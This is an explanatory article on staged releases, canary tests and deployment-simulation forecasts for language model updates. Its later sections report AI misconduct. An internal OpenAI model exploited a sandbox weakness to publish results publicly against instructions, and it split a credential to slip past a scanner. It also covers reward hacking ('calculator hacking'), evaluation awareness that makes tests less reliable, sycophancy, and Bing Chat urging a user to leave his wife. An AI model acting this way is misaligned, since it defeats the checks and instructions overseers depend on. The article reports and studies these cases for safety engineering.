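# Staged rollouts, canary releases and trusted-tester phases for language model updates

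## What a staged release is and what counts as an update

In a staged release, developers give changed software to a few people first and to everyone later, with checks in between. Companies that run web services have long worked this way. Providers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have adopted the practice and added some steps of their own. An update is any change that alters what users get from a model. New weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are the obvious case, but a reworded instruction or a different default setting also counts.

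### One update, from finished candidate to every user

A hypothetical company runs a chat assistant for ten million people and has trained a new version to give shorter answers. Few real providers use every step below, or use them in this order.

The team first fixes the candidate as a snapshot, a dated version that will not change while people test it. The team then runs an offline evaluation, testing the model on prepared prompts before any user sees it. This takes few resources and can be repeated after every change, but it provides limited evidence. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes how a team built a model-based filter that removed 95% of the false alarms about leaked passwords and keys in an offline dataset. That team treated the result only as enough evidence to start live experiments.

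Next the company tests the candidate on real traffic. In a deployment simulation, the team takes past conversations, deletes the old model's reply and has the candidate write a new one. This method misses rare events. OpenAI did not expect to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages (*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, 2026). A shadow test uses live requests. The service sends a copy of each request to the candidate, but the user sees only the old model's answer. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's guidance on running large services, calls this "traffic teeing". A shadow test puts the candidate under the day's actual load, but it cannot show how users would have responded to the candidate's answers.

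The first people outside the company to see the new model's output are 200 trusted testers, individuals or organisations that the provider has chosen to use a model before general release. The provider then opens an opt-in alpha to 5,000 users who have volunteered to try an unfinished version. Providers label such phases loosely, as "beta", "preview" or "experimental". Google, for example, releases experimental versions of its Gemini models to gather feedback and warns developers that they are not stable.

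The company also enters the unreleased model in an anonymous test, where the public uses it under a codename that hides its maker. The best-known venue is Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena (2026) collects at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model, and marks pre-release scores as preliminary until it has enough new votes. The practice is common. *Celebrating Community Impact*, which the platform published under its earlier name, LMArena, reports more than 300 pre-release tests.

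The update now reaches people who did not ask for it. The canary is the first small share of live traffic to receive it, here 1% of users for a day, while engineers watch for faults. An A/B test randomly assigns users to the old or the new version and compares the results, here with 5% of users on each side for two weeks. In the staged rollout proper, the company then widens access to a quarter of users, to half and to all, deciding at each step whether to continue or stop. If something goes wrong, the company can order a rollback, which returns users to the earlier version. *Canary Release* (2014), a short guide to the technique, describes rollback as simply routing users back to the old software. This is quick as long as the old version is still running, but it does not undo what people have already done based on the new version's answers.

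| Step | People who see the new model's answers | What it can reveal | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluation | No users | Failures on prompts that somebody thought to prepare | Nothing to undo |
| Deployment simulation | No users | How often a behaviour would appear in recent conversations | Nothing to undo |
| Shadow test | No users | Crashes, delays and odd output under live load | Yes, by switching off the copying |
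| Trusted testers | 200 | Failures that need expertise or persistence to find | Access yes, what testers have learned no |
| Opt-in alpha | 5,000 | Problems in everyday use by enthusiasts | Yes, apart from answers already used |
| Anonymous test | A few thousand voters | Which answers strangers prefer when they see no brand | Yes, though copied answers stay public |
| Canary | 100,000 | Frequent or severe faults | Yes, apart from answers already used |
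| A/B test | 500,000 | Differences in what users choose and do | Yes, apart from answers already used |
| Wider stages | 2.5 million, then 5 million | Rarer faults, strain on capacity | Yes, with more answers already used |
| Full release | 10 million | Very rare faults and slow effects | Only while the old version can still serve |

Actual rollouts can be cruder. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, GPT-6 started reaching paying ChatGPT users on 7 October 2026, and the Free and low-cost Go plans were to follow the next day. One day leaves little time to decide carefully whether to continue. The two groups also got different models, GPT-6 Sol for paying users and the cheaper GPT-6 Luna for the others. A day of paid use could reveal problems in the new interface that both groups shared, but it would hardly test Luna.

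### What can change under the same name

A new model name tells users that something is different. Many updates arrive without one, and they come in at least five kinds:

- New weights. In October 2025 OpenAI gave GPT-5 Instant, a fast model in ChatGPT, further training to recognise signs of mental distress. The name stayed as it was, as OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show.
- A new system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider places ahead of each conversation. On 22 January 2026 OpenAI used one to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational.
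- A different default reasoning effort, meaning how long the model works on a problem before it answers. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the standard setting of GPT-5.2 Thinking because users preferred faster replies. By mistake it also shortened the "Extended" setting, and did not restore it until 4 February.
- Memory features, which carry facts from one conversation into later ones. In June 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new memory system, starting with subscribers to two paid plans in the United States. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* gives the company's own figures, in which factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%.
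- New serving software, the programs that run the weights and deliver the output. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and Luna, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had made both models worse at understanding pictures. The entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* advises customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

A user who notices a difference usually cannot tell which part of the system changed. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, it promised more readable answers with fewer bullet points but did not say whether it had changed the weights or the instructions.

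Small edits to a system prompt can affect a model's performance. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to its programming assistant, Claude Code, that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests later found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days, according to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Changing the system prompt can also be the quickest way to fix a bad update. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o was notorious for its sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of truth or their interests), and the company's first fix was a new system prompt, as Willison (2025) noted in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*.

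Claude Code is a harness, the software around a model that supplies its instructions, memory and tools. The word-limit instruction was one of three harness changes behind a run of complaints that spring. Another change introduced a bug that, after a session had been idle for over an hour, discarded the model's earlier reasoning at every turn instead of just once. This made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. Developers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected. Evaluations therefore test a model in a particular harness, and their results may not carry over to another.

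Users who need a model to stay the same can request a snapshot by name. They can also use an alias, a stable name whose underlying version the provider can change. OpenAI's alias "chat-latest" follows the model currently used in ChatGPT, and the company pointed it to a new version on 24 November 2026. Google promises two weeks' notice by email before it changes the version behind its "latest" names. A name's format doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists "claude-sonnet-4-5" as an alias and the similar-looking "claude-sonnet-4-6" as a snapshot.

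Even a snapshot's behaviour can change slightly. Anthropic keeps the weights and configuration constant but may change the surrounding machinery, such as safety filters and the code that picks each word, and acknowledges that this occasionally shifts behaviour a little. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (Wu and Xu, 2026) measured such effects on a small open model with 500 test questions. Processing a question alone instead of in a batch of 50 changed the model's top choice for the next token (a word or piece of a word) on 1% of the questions. Swapping one version of a core calculation for a mathematically equivalent one changed it on 8% when the arithmetic ran at low precision. The changes clustered where the model's top two tokens were almost equally likely, and they barely affected average scores.

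### Why the software canary does not transfer unchanged

The word canary comes from coal mining, where miners took caged canaries underground because their small size and fast breathing make them succumb to poisonous gas before people do. In software, Google defines canarying as deploying a change to part of a service for a limited time and evaluating it. The part of the service that keeps the old version is the control.

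Google's worked example shows why engineers like the method. A faulty release makes 20% of the requests it handles fail. Sending it only 5% of traffic reduces the overall failure rate from 20% to 1%. Engineers can still see the fault by comparing error codes between canary and control, and an automatic rule can then stop the release.

All this depends on failures that a machine can count. A broken program often crashes, slows down or returns an error, but a language model that has got worse usually still returns a fluent answer, which the server logs as a success. In *Safe Evaluation and Rollout of AI Models*, a talk about developing Microsoft's Azure Copilot assistant, Burns (2025) said that releases of models and prompts rarely give a clean "working" or "broken" signal, so a team has to judge them in aggregate over many different inputs.

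Variation between runs makes faults in an update harder to detect. Models usually pick each word partly at random, so a single good or bad answer proves little. Faults can also be intermittent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes serving bugs from August and September 2025, one of which could make a prompt fail on one request and work on the next. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The bugs reached the public even though Anthropic's normal practice included releasing to small canary groups.

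An update can also have mixed results. Suppose it improves 6% of replies and worsens 4%. That is a gain on average, but if the worse replies are mostly to medical questions, or mostly in Portuguese, the average hides the most important finding. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that a new version could do worse on some tasks even when most of its measures had improved, and gave this as the reason for letting customers stay on a fixed version. A developer quotes the passage in the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*.

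Canary releases are still useful for language models. They catch crashes and delays, as they do in other software, and some changes in behaviour also set off automatic alarms. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a snapshot of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it, because monitoring tools had detected a rise in flagged content. The update was meant to improve the length of replies. Engineers call a measure like flagged content a guardrail metric, meaning that it must not get worse, whatever happens to the main measure of success.

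### Faults, preferences and hazardous capabilities

Providers hold an update back to find faults, to measure what users prefer, or to limit who can use a hazardous capability, and one phase may serve more than one of these purposes. The purpose of a phase determines who should be in it and when it should end.

Canary releases and A/B tests are easy to confuse. Google calls canarying "effectively an A/B testing process", and the mechanics are the same, since both compare two versions on two groups. *Canary Release* advises keeping them separate because a canary should produce results within minutes or hours, while an A/B test can need days to gather enough data. Running both on the same users can also muddle the results. The difference in time is probably smaller for language models, because a decline in answer quality takes longer to show than a crash. The two still serve different purposes,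 since a canary is meant to find faults, and users in an A/B test may well prefer the faulty version if the fault is flattery.

Limiting access to a hazardous capability requires a different group of users. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Rosalind, a model for biological research, only to organisations approved through a trusted-access programme, and it requires separate approval for models trained for tasks such as testing whether a software flaw is exploitable. Such a restriction can last as long as the provider judges the capability too dangerous for general use, or until outsiders have had time to prepare, however much traffic passes without problems. Giving outsiders time to prepare was part of the reason OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019. Vetting also makes the group less representative of other users. Approved biologists can report whether the model helps with their research, but their satisfaction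 is weak evidence of what the general public would like or what someone with worse intentions would try.

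## Deciding what only live use can show

Before exposing anyone to an update, a team has to decide which questions it can answer only with real users. OpenAI has long argued that there are many. Under its policy of iterative deployment, it releases systems early and in steps so that both the company and society learn from their use.

### The case for learning from release

OpenAI's first evidence came from GPT-3, a language model that it began offering to outside developers in June 2020. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation. Past propaganda campaigns had relied on people writing long misleading articles, so OpenAI capped the length of the text that customers could generate. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that, in a pilot study, such caps had little effect on how often customers broke the rules. It also reports that OpenAI caught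 hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for purposes well beyond disinformation, including spam for dubious medical products. This is still some of the best evidence for iterative deployment, because it lets readers compare a definite expectation with what people did.

In 2023 OpenAI extended the argument to society. *Planning for AGI and beyond* discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It argues that gradual release gives people and governments time to adjust while the stakes are low, and makes it less likely that developers will have only "one shot to get it right". *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) adds that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". OpenAI still treated testing before release as necessary, and the same post describes more than six months of safety work on GPT-4 before its release.

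OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) bases its case for learning from deployment on the assumption that progress is continuous. If it is, each system prepares developers for the next, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If AGI instead arrives in one sudden jump, developers can only practice for it by treating today's weaker systems with more caution than they seem to need, as OpenAI says it did with GPT-2. The case for deployment therefore depends on how closely each model resembles its successor, and OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are not definitive for later ones.

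OpenAI has always allowed for exceptions. In 2023 it said it would change its plans if the harms of deployment began to outweigh the benefits, and in 2025 it mentioned limiting some models to trusted users. It made an exception in September 2026 for GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this was its first model able to find and exploit unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, so it needed stronger safeguards before release. The first stage was still short, as Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get the model first and paying customers "in the coming days".

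Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that by late November OpenAI's leaders wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards in place before each increase. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grows, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Under this proposal, companies would need more of the evidence before a release than under the 2025 statement.

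### What the critics object to

Miles Brundage, first author of the 2022 post on GPT-3 and formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected to the 2025 statement because he thought it tipped the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Every stage of a rollout raises the same question of who has to prove what. A team that continues unless somebody proves harm will tend to treat an ambiguous warning as permission. OpenAI did roughly this with the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company launched it because users in the A/B test liked it.

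Another objection is that the public carries the risk. In October 2026 Altman argued that the world should accept some misuse, scams and hacks because the benefits of AI far outweigh them (Revell, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*). He may be right about the total, but benefits to other people do not compensate the victim of a scam. Some victims are not users. In 2026 two OpenAI models were involved in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about it until a week later. OpenAI responded by isolating its testing environments better, among other changes. No public release was involved, so a company can put outsiders at risk before a model has any users to learn from.

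Competition makes both problems worse, because a staged rollout protects people mainly through the waiting between stages, and waiting costs money. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, said a company that tries to anticipate every kind of interaction may take so long that competitors undercut it. OpenAI leaders Altman and Pachocki (2026) called the incentives of commercial and national competition "hard to escape" in *Built for broad benefit* and proposed an international body that could coordinate a slowdown.

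Finally, some harms cannot be undone. A provider can withdraw a hosted model in a day, but it cannot recall downloaded weights or make a secret private again after the model has helped someone steal it.

Developers do learn from live use, and none of these objections implies otherwise. The dispute is about who is harmed while they learn, and whether they could have learned the same things with less harm.

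### Bing Chat, February 2023

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft opened a limited preview of a new version of Bing with a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology. The company had looked for potential harms before the launch (Microsoft, 2023).

A week later Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, talked to the chatbot for two hours. According to his article *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023), the conversation started normally. He then asked about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the personality that people hide, and the chatbot wrote about hacking computers and spreading misinformation. After about an hour it wrote that it loved him, and it then urged him to leave his wife. When he asked for help buying a rake, it gave sensible advice and then declared its love again.

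Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* appeared the day after Roose's conversation and reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive or drift into a tone that its designers had not intended. Microsoft suggested two causes. Very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes mirrored the user's tone. Microsoft also had not fully expected people to use the chatbot for "social entertainment". Of the testers' ratings of the AI answers, 71% were positive, so a team that watched only the ratings would have judged the test a success.

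On 17 February, ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited each session to five turns (a turn is one question and one reply) and each user to 50 turns a day. Only about 1% of conversations had run to 50 or more messages, according to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*. Many testers asked for longer chats, and within days Microsoft raised the limits to six turns a session and 60 a day, according to its *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions*. By 1 June the limits were 30 and 300, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*.

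Microsoft presented the episode as proof that the preview worked. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab" (also reported in Mollman, 2023, *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing have OpenAI and Microsoft*). Another executive, Yusuf Mehdi, said that Microsoft had not expected people to hold conversations lasting hours. In an interview for WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023), he said there had been a handful of bad cases among a million testers. The same article includes Narayanan's comment on competition and his view that Microsoft had not released the product responsibly.

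"Impossible" is too strong, because an employee told to keep talking for an evening could have had much the same conversation as Roose. Microsoft had not thought to try this, although a live test had produced a warning eleven weeks before the launch. On 23 November 2022, Fortune (2023) reported, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney, the code name of the Bing chatbot, had produced the words "you are irrelevant and doomed". Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*, found that the customer service representative who answered did not seem to know what the complaint was about. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Microsoft's web services, first said that there had been no such negative feedback, then acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. The complaint may concern a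 somewhat different system, because Microsoft's tests in India had begun with earlier models, but it was still a warning that did not reach the people who could act on it.

The preview exposed the failure within days, with fairly little harm. But its testers included journalists who published what they saw, an advantage most canary releases lack.

### Which failures appear at which stage

Bing's failures in long conversations are one of several kinds that prepared tests tend to miss. Prepared tests can also give misleading results when a model detects that it is being tested. Small live tests work well for finding some of these failures but are nearly useless for finding others.

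| Kind of failure | Would a small live test show it? | Would full release show it? | What might show it sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen uses | Often, if staff read the conversations | Yes, including uses that spread slowly | Studying how people use the current version |
| Very long conversations | Yes, if the test lasts long enough | Yes | Testers with instructions to keep talking |
| Interaction with memory and tools | Yes, on real accounts with real tools | Yes | Test accounts with months of history |
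| Determined attackers | Rarely | Partly, since skilled attackers hide | Paying experts to attack the model |
| Rare events at scale | Usually not | Yes, if monitoring picks them out | Prompts written to provoke them |
| Effects that build up over weeks | Only if it runs for weeks | Poorly, because nobody is left to compare | Studies of the current version over months |

**Unforeseen uses.** Bing's testers began using the search tool for entertainment within a week, but some uses grow too slowly for a launch test to catch. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much a year earlier. A two-week test of one update could not have shown that change. A provider can detect it by studying how people use the current version, without exposing anyone to a new one.

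If 1% of conversations reach 50 messages, as at Bing, a canary with 10,000 conversations will contain about 100 of these very long ones. That is plenty if the team looks at them separately. But a one-hour canary is too short to capture a full two-hour conversation.

Prepared prompts often lack the history that a real account has built up. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this was general. It also suspected that several changes in the April 2025 update had combined to cause the sycophancy, though each had looked beneficial separately. A live test includes such combinations automatically, but the team still needs a measure that can detect their effects. OpenAI's A/B test did not have one for sycophancy.

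**Determined attackers.** A random 1% of users will include few skilled attackers, and those few have no reason to reveal their methods during the test. Full release attracts more of them, but the provider learns only about the attackers it detects, some of whom will already have succeeded.

A canary release can miss rare failures. OpenAI gives the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. If each of the ten million users in the earlier example has one conversation a day, the one-day canary of 100,000 people has about a 1% chance of encountering this failure. After full release, it will happen about once a day.

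**Effects that build up over weeks.** OpenAI listed emotional over-reliance among its concerns about the GPT-4o update, but its research on the subject was not yet part of its release process. Such effects are harder to study once everyone has the new version, because a rise in dependence could come from the update, the season or something in the news. Slow effects call for running the test longer rather than on more people, with a small group kept on the old version for months as a comparison.

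### A long-running model inside OpenAI, 2026

In 2026 OpenAI let some of its employees use a model that could work unaided for very long periods. The model often kept trying when it met a restriction in its sandbox, the closed environment in which it ran, whereas OpenAI's earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives two examples. In one, staff had the model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat. The contest's instructions asked for submissions on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published its result. In the other example, a scanner detected a login credential and blocked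 the model. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and put them back together when its program ran, so the scanner never read it whole.

OpenAI's existing evaluations had not caught this behaviour. The company paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of a model's actions and can halt a session. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access.

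Iterative deployment worked about as well as one could hope here, though the case is better evidence for limited use by a company's own staff than for early public release. Even this test had an effect that OpenAI could not reverse. The company quickly closed the public submission, but other contestants had already read it, and several later record entries cited it, including one from a rival company's model, Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The leaked information happened to be a useful training technique, but a method of breaking into computers could have spread in the same way.

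### Sorting the open questions

Before exposing users to an update, a team should settle any question whose worst plausible answer would mean serious harm, harm to bystanders, or harm that a rollback could not undo. It should also settle beforehand any question that existing conversations or a few days of testing could answer. The remaining questions justify exposure, provided that the test is large and long enough to answer them and somebody is assigned to read the results. If a question is too dangerous to answer with live users and private testing cannot settle it, the team should hold the update back or restrict who gets it.

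By this rule, Microsoft should have tried two-hour conversations before the preview, since that would have taken a few evenings. The preview was a good way to learn what people would want from a chatbot inside a search engine.

A team can't decide whether a question needs live use to answer it if nobody has thought of the question. The team therefore has to limit the harm an unforeseen failure could do, for example by first releasing the model without the ability to send messages or change files, and adding such tools once the first users have had time to find problems.

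The hypothetical company with the shorter answers might sort its questions like this:

- **Do the shorter answers leave out warnings about dangerous drug combinations?** Settle this first. The company can run past medical questions through the new model, and a user might act on a bad answer before any rollback.
- **Can an attacker get around the safety training more easily?** Settle this first, with people hired to try.
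- **Does the model become curt or confused after 60 turns?** Try it in-house, then check again in the opt-in alpha, where enthusiasts will probably hold longer conversations than employees do.
- **Do people have to ask more follow-up questions?** This justifies exposure. Only users can answer it, and the likely harm is annoyance.
- **Do people gradually stop checking what the model tells them?** This also justifies exposure, but two weeks will not answer it. The company should keep some users on the old version for several months and compare the two groups.

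## Replaying past conversations before any user is exposed

The hypothetical company can run old medical questions through its new model to look for missing drug warnings. OpenAI has developed the same idea into a method for forecasting how often a model will misbehave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this method on releases in the GPT-5 series and compared the forecasts with the responses users later received.

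### From an old conversation to a forecast

Deployment simulation has five steps:

1. The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. OpenAI used ChatGPT conversations from people who let the company improve its models with their data, and its software first removed account identifiers and other identifying details.
2. The team keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and deletes everything after it, starting with the old model's reply.
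3. The candidate writes the next reply, in a setting as close to the real service as the team can make it.
4. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. A grader (another model with fixed instructions) then checks each reply for every kind on the list. OpenAI's list had 20, from hateful content to invented tool results.
5. The share of replies that the grader marks as bad becomes the forecast. After the release, the team runs the same grader on real conversations to see how good the forecast was.

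Williams and colleagues write r(X → Y) for the rate of a behaviour when candidate X answers conversations from the deployed model Y. They use it to estimate r(X), the rate once X has its own users.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all of them "Thinking" versions, which reason before answering.

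### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, which means half of the forecasts were at least that far off. With an error of that size, a forecast of 10 bad replies per 100,000 could correspond to a true rate of 6.67 or 15. If the current model's rate is 8, that forecast is therefore weak evidence that the new model is worse.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 varied widely in quality, as these rates per 100,000 replies show:

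| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating as fact what the model's own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

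The forecast for tool results accurately predicted a threefold rise, but the forecast for emotional reliance missed a rise of about two and a half times. Eight of the eleven forecasts for disallowed content were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

The method did better at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, and the replays predicted the direction in 12 of them. OpenAI's usual test, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, predicted 7 correctly. Three of its six misses concerned extremism, where the test found no bad replies from any model, so it could not detect a change.

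The 92% figure is less useful than it sounds, because a team cannot know before release which rates will change by 1.5 times. Across all 27 comparisons, including those with small changes, the replays got 20 right and the usual test got 16 right.

Williams and colleagues also compared replay with a baseline forecast that every rate would stay the same. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the number of bad replies they later counted. Replay scored better in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average. It scored better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 steadier ones.

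OpenAI registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The researchers later corrected two mistakes, both of which had made their method look better than it was. The March forecasts beat the usual test in 7 of 9 categories, which could easily be chance (p = 0.13). The final figure is 6 of 9 (p = 0.047), but the researchers do not count it as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the results.

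On this evidence, a large predicted rise is a good reason to investigate before launch. A low forecast is a poor reason to relax.

### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something, and it did this more than any earlier model in the series. OpenAI named this "calculator hacking" and classed it as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

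When the researchers replayed older conversations through GPT-5.1, their automated audit detected calculator hacking. They ran this test after release, but it would have revealed the problem if run beforehand. Encouragingly, conversations with an older model could bring out a new fault. But calculator hacking was GPT-5.1's most frequent misbehaviour, so the result is little evidence of how well the audit would detect rarer ones.

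The audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers assumed that the audit catches any behaviour that appears at least ten times. A behaviour that occurs in one reply in 35,000 should appear about 20 times in a sample that large, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If the assumption is right, GPT-5.4 probably had no new misbehaviour more common than one in 35,000 replies. A slightly rarer one could still occur nearly 300 times a day if the model produces ten million replies a day.

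Calculator hacking also had the worst forecast for GPT-5.4, too low by a factor of 21. To find out why, the researchers split the error into two parts. They first compared the real rate with r(5.4 → 5.4), the rate when GPT-5.4 answers its own users' conversations again. Any gap must come from differences between the simulation and the live service. They then compared r(5.4 → 5.4) with r(5.4 → 5.2), where only the source of the conversations differs. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. Without those simulation errors, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

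The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from the live service, which they have since fixed. Using old conversations also caused errors, though smaller ones, and fresher conversations may help. Misbehaviour rates often changed more from week to week under one model than they did at the next release, though OpenAI was also editing system prompts during those weeks.

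### Whether the model can tell that it is in a test

Replay is also less affected than prepared tests by evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Models increasingly show this awareness, and one that behaves well only when it expects to be graded will get a misleadingly good score. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

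Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways:

| Measure | Prepared tests | Replayed chats | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate GPT-5.2 call, shown the transcript, classifies it as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.12% | 5.38% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, 0% in capability tests | 0.007% | 0.018% |
| The model's reasoning deals with how others oversee or grade it | 0.84–76% | 0.076% | 0.12% |

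The prepared tests were easy to recognize from obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The false alarms in real traffic came mostly from people who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

In this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued its own old conversations. A candidate model normally continues another model's conversations and might notice that the earlier replies do not sound like its own. The GPT-5.4 forecast is somewhat reassuring. Using GPT-5.2's conversations, the researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would mention being in an evaluation in its reasoning 2.7 times per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 2.2.

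Replay is more necessary for later models, but its results are harder to trust. According to the news site Transformer, GPT-6 Astra expressed awareness of being tested much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded that this made its tests less useful. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that in November GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of this awareness.

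Astra also relies less on written reasoning. OpenAI's graders need that reasoning to recognise some faults, such as a model stating something it has privately judged untrue. If a model stops writing such thoughts down, the grader will miss the fault both in the simulation and in the check after release. The predicted and measured rates would then both be too low, and the forecast would appear accurate.

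### Replaying the work of agents

Agent sessions, in which the model acts through tools instead of only answering, are much harder to replay than chatbot conversations. A single coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls whose results depend on the state of files and online services at the time. If the team lets an unreleased model use the live systems, the model may cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

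OpenAI's solution is to have another model invent the result of each tool call. For realism, this tool simulator can draw on four sources:

- the original session, so that an identical call can get an identical result
- a copy of the code from that time, in which it can run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

The researchers tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4 for the last turn of each session. A judge model then compared the real and simulated endings and picked the one it judged to be real. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra sources and 49.5% of the time with all of them, nearly the 50% expected from guessing.

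That result is impressive, but the team used only sessions with a complete record of the code, and tuned the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds. The original session also helps less when the new model takes a very different path, which is when a forecast would matter most. OpenAI got more direct evidence by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own sessions, and found rates of misbehaviour roughly within the margin of error of the real ones. Before GPT-5.5 was released, the same tests showed that it was worse than GPT-5.4 in most categories. OpenAI has since included the method in its release documents, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasts from internal Codex traffic.

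### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Outside researchers do not have a provider's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to have their conversations published. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through each of three newer models. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts were right 64% of the time about which of two models would do better on a given behaviour.

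*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that WildChat even brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at about the rate real users had encountered. But errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely tied to agents as in the others. This is unsurprising, as about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages and 3% were just a single greeting.

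Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies by how often a GPT-5.4 judge found a fault in their replies to WildChat prompts. Eleven of these models also appeared in a ranking from Petri, Anthropic's tool for probing models with invented scenarios, and the two rankings ordered 53 of the 55 pairs of models the same way. This agreement is hard to interpret because Petri is meant to find rare and dangerous behaviour, but both rankings may mostly reflect common faults such as made-up facts.

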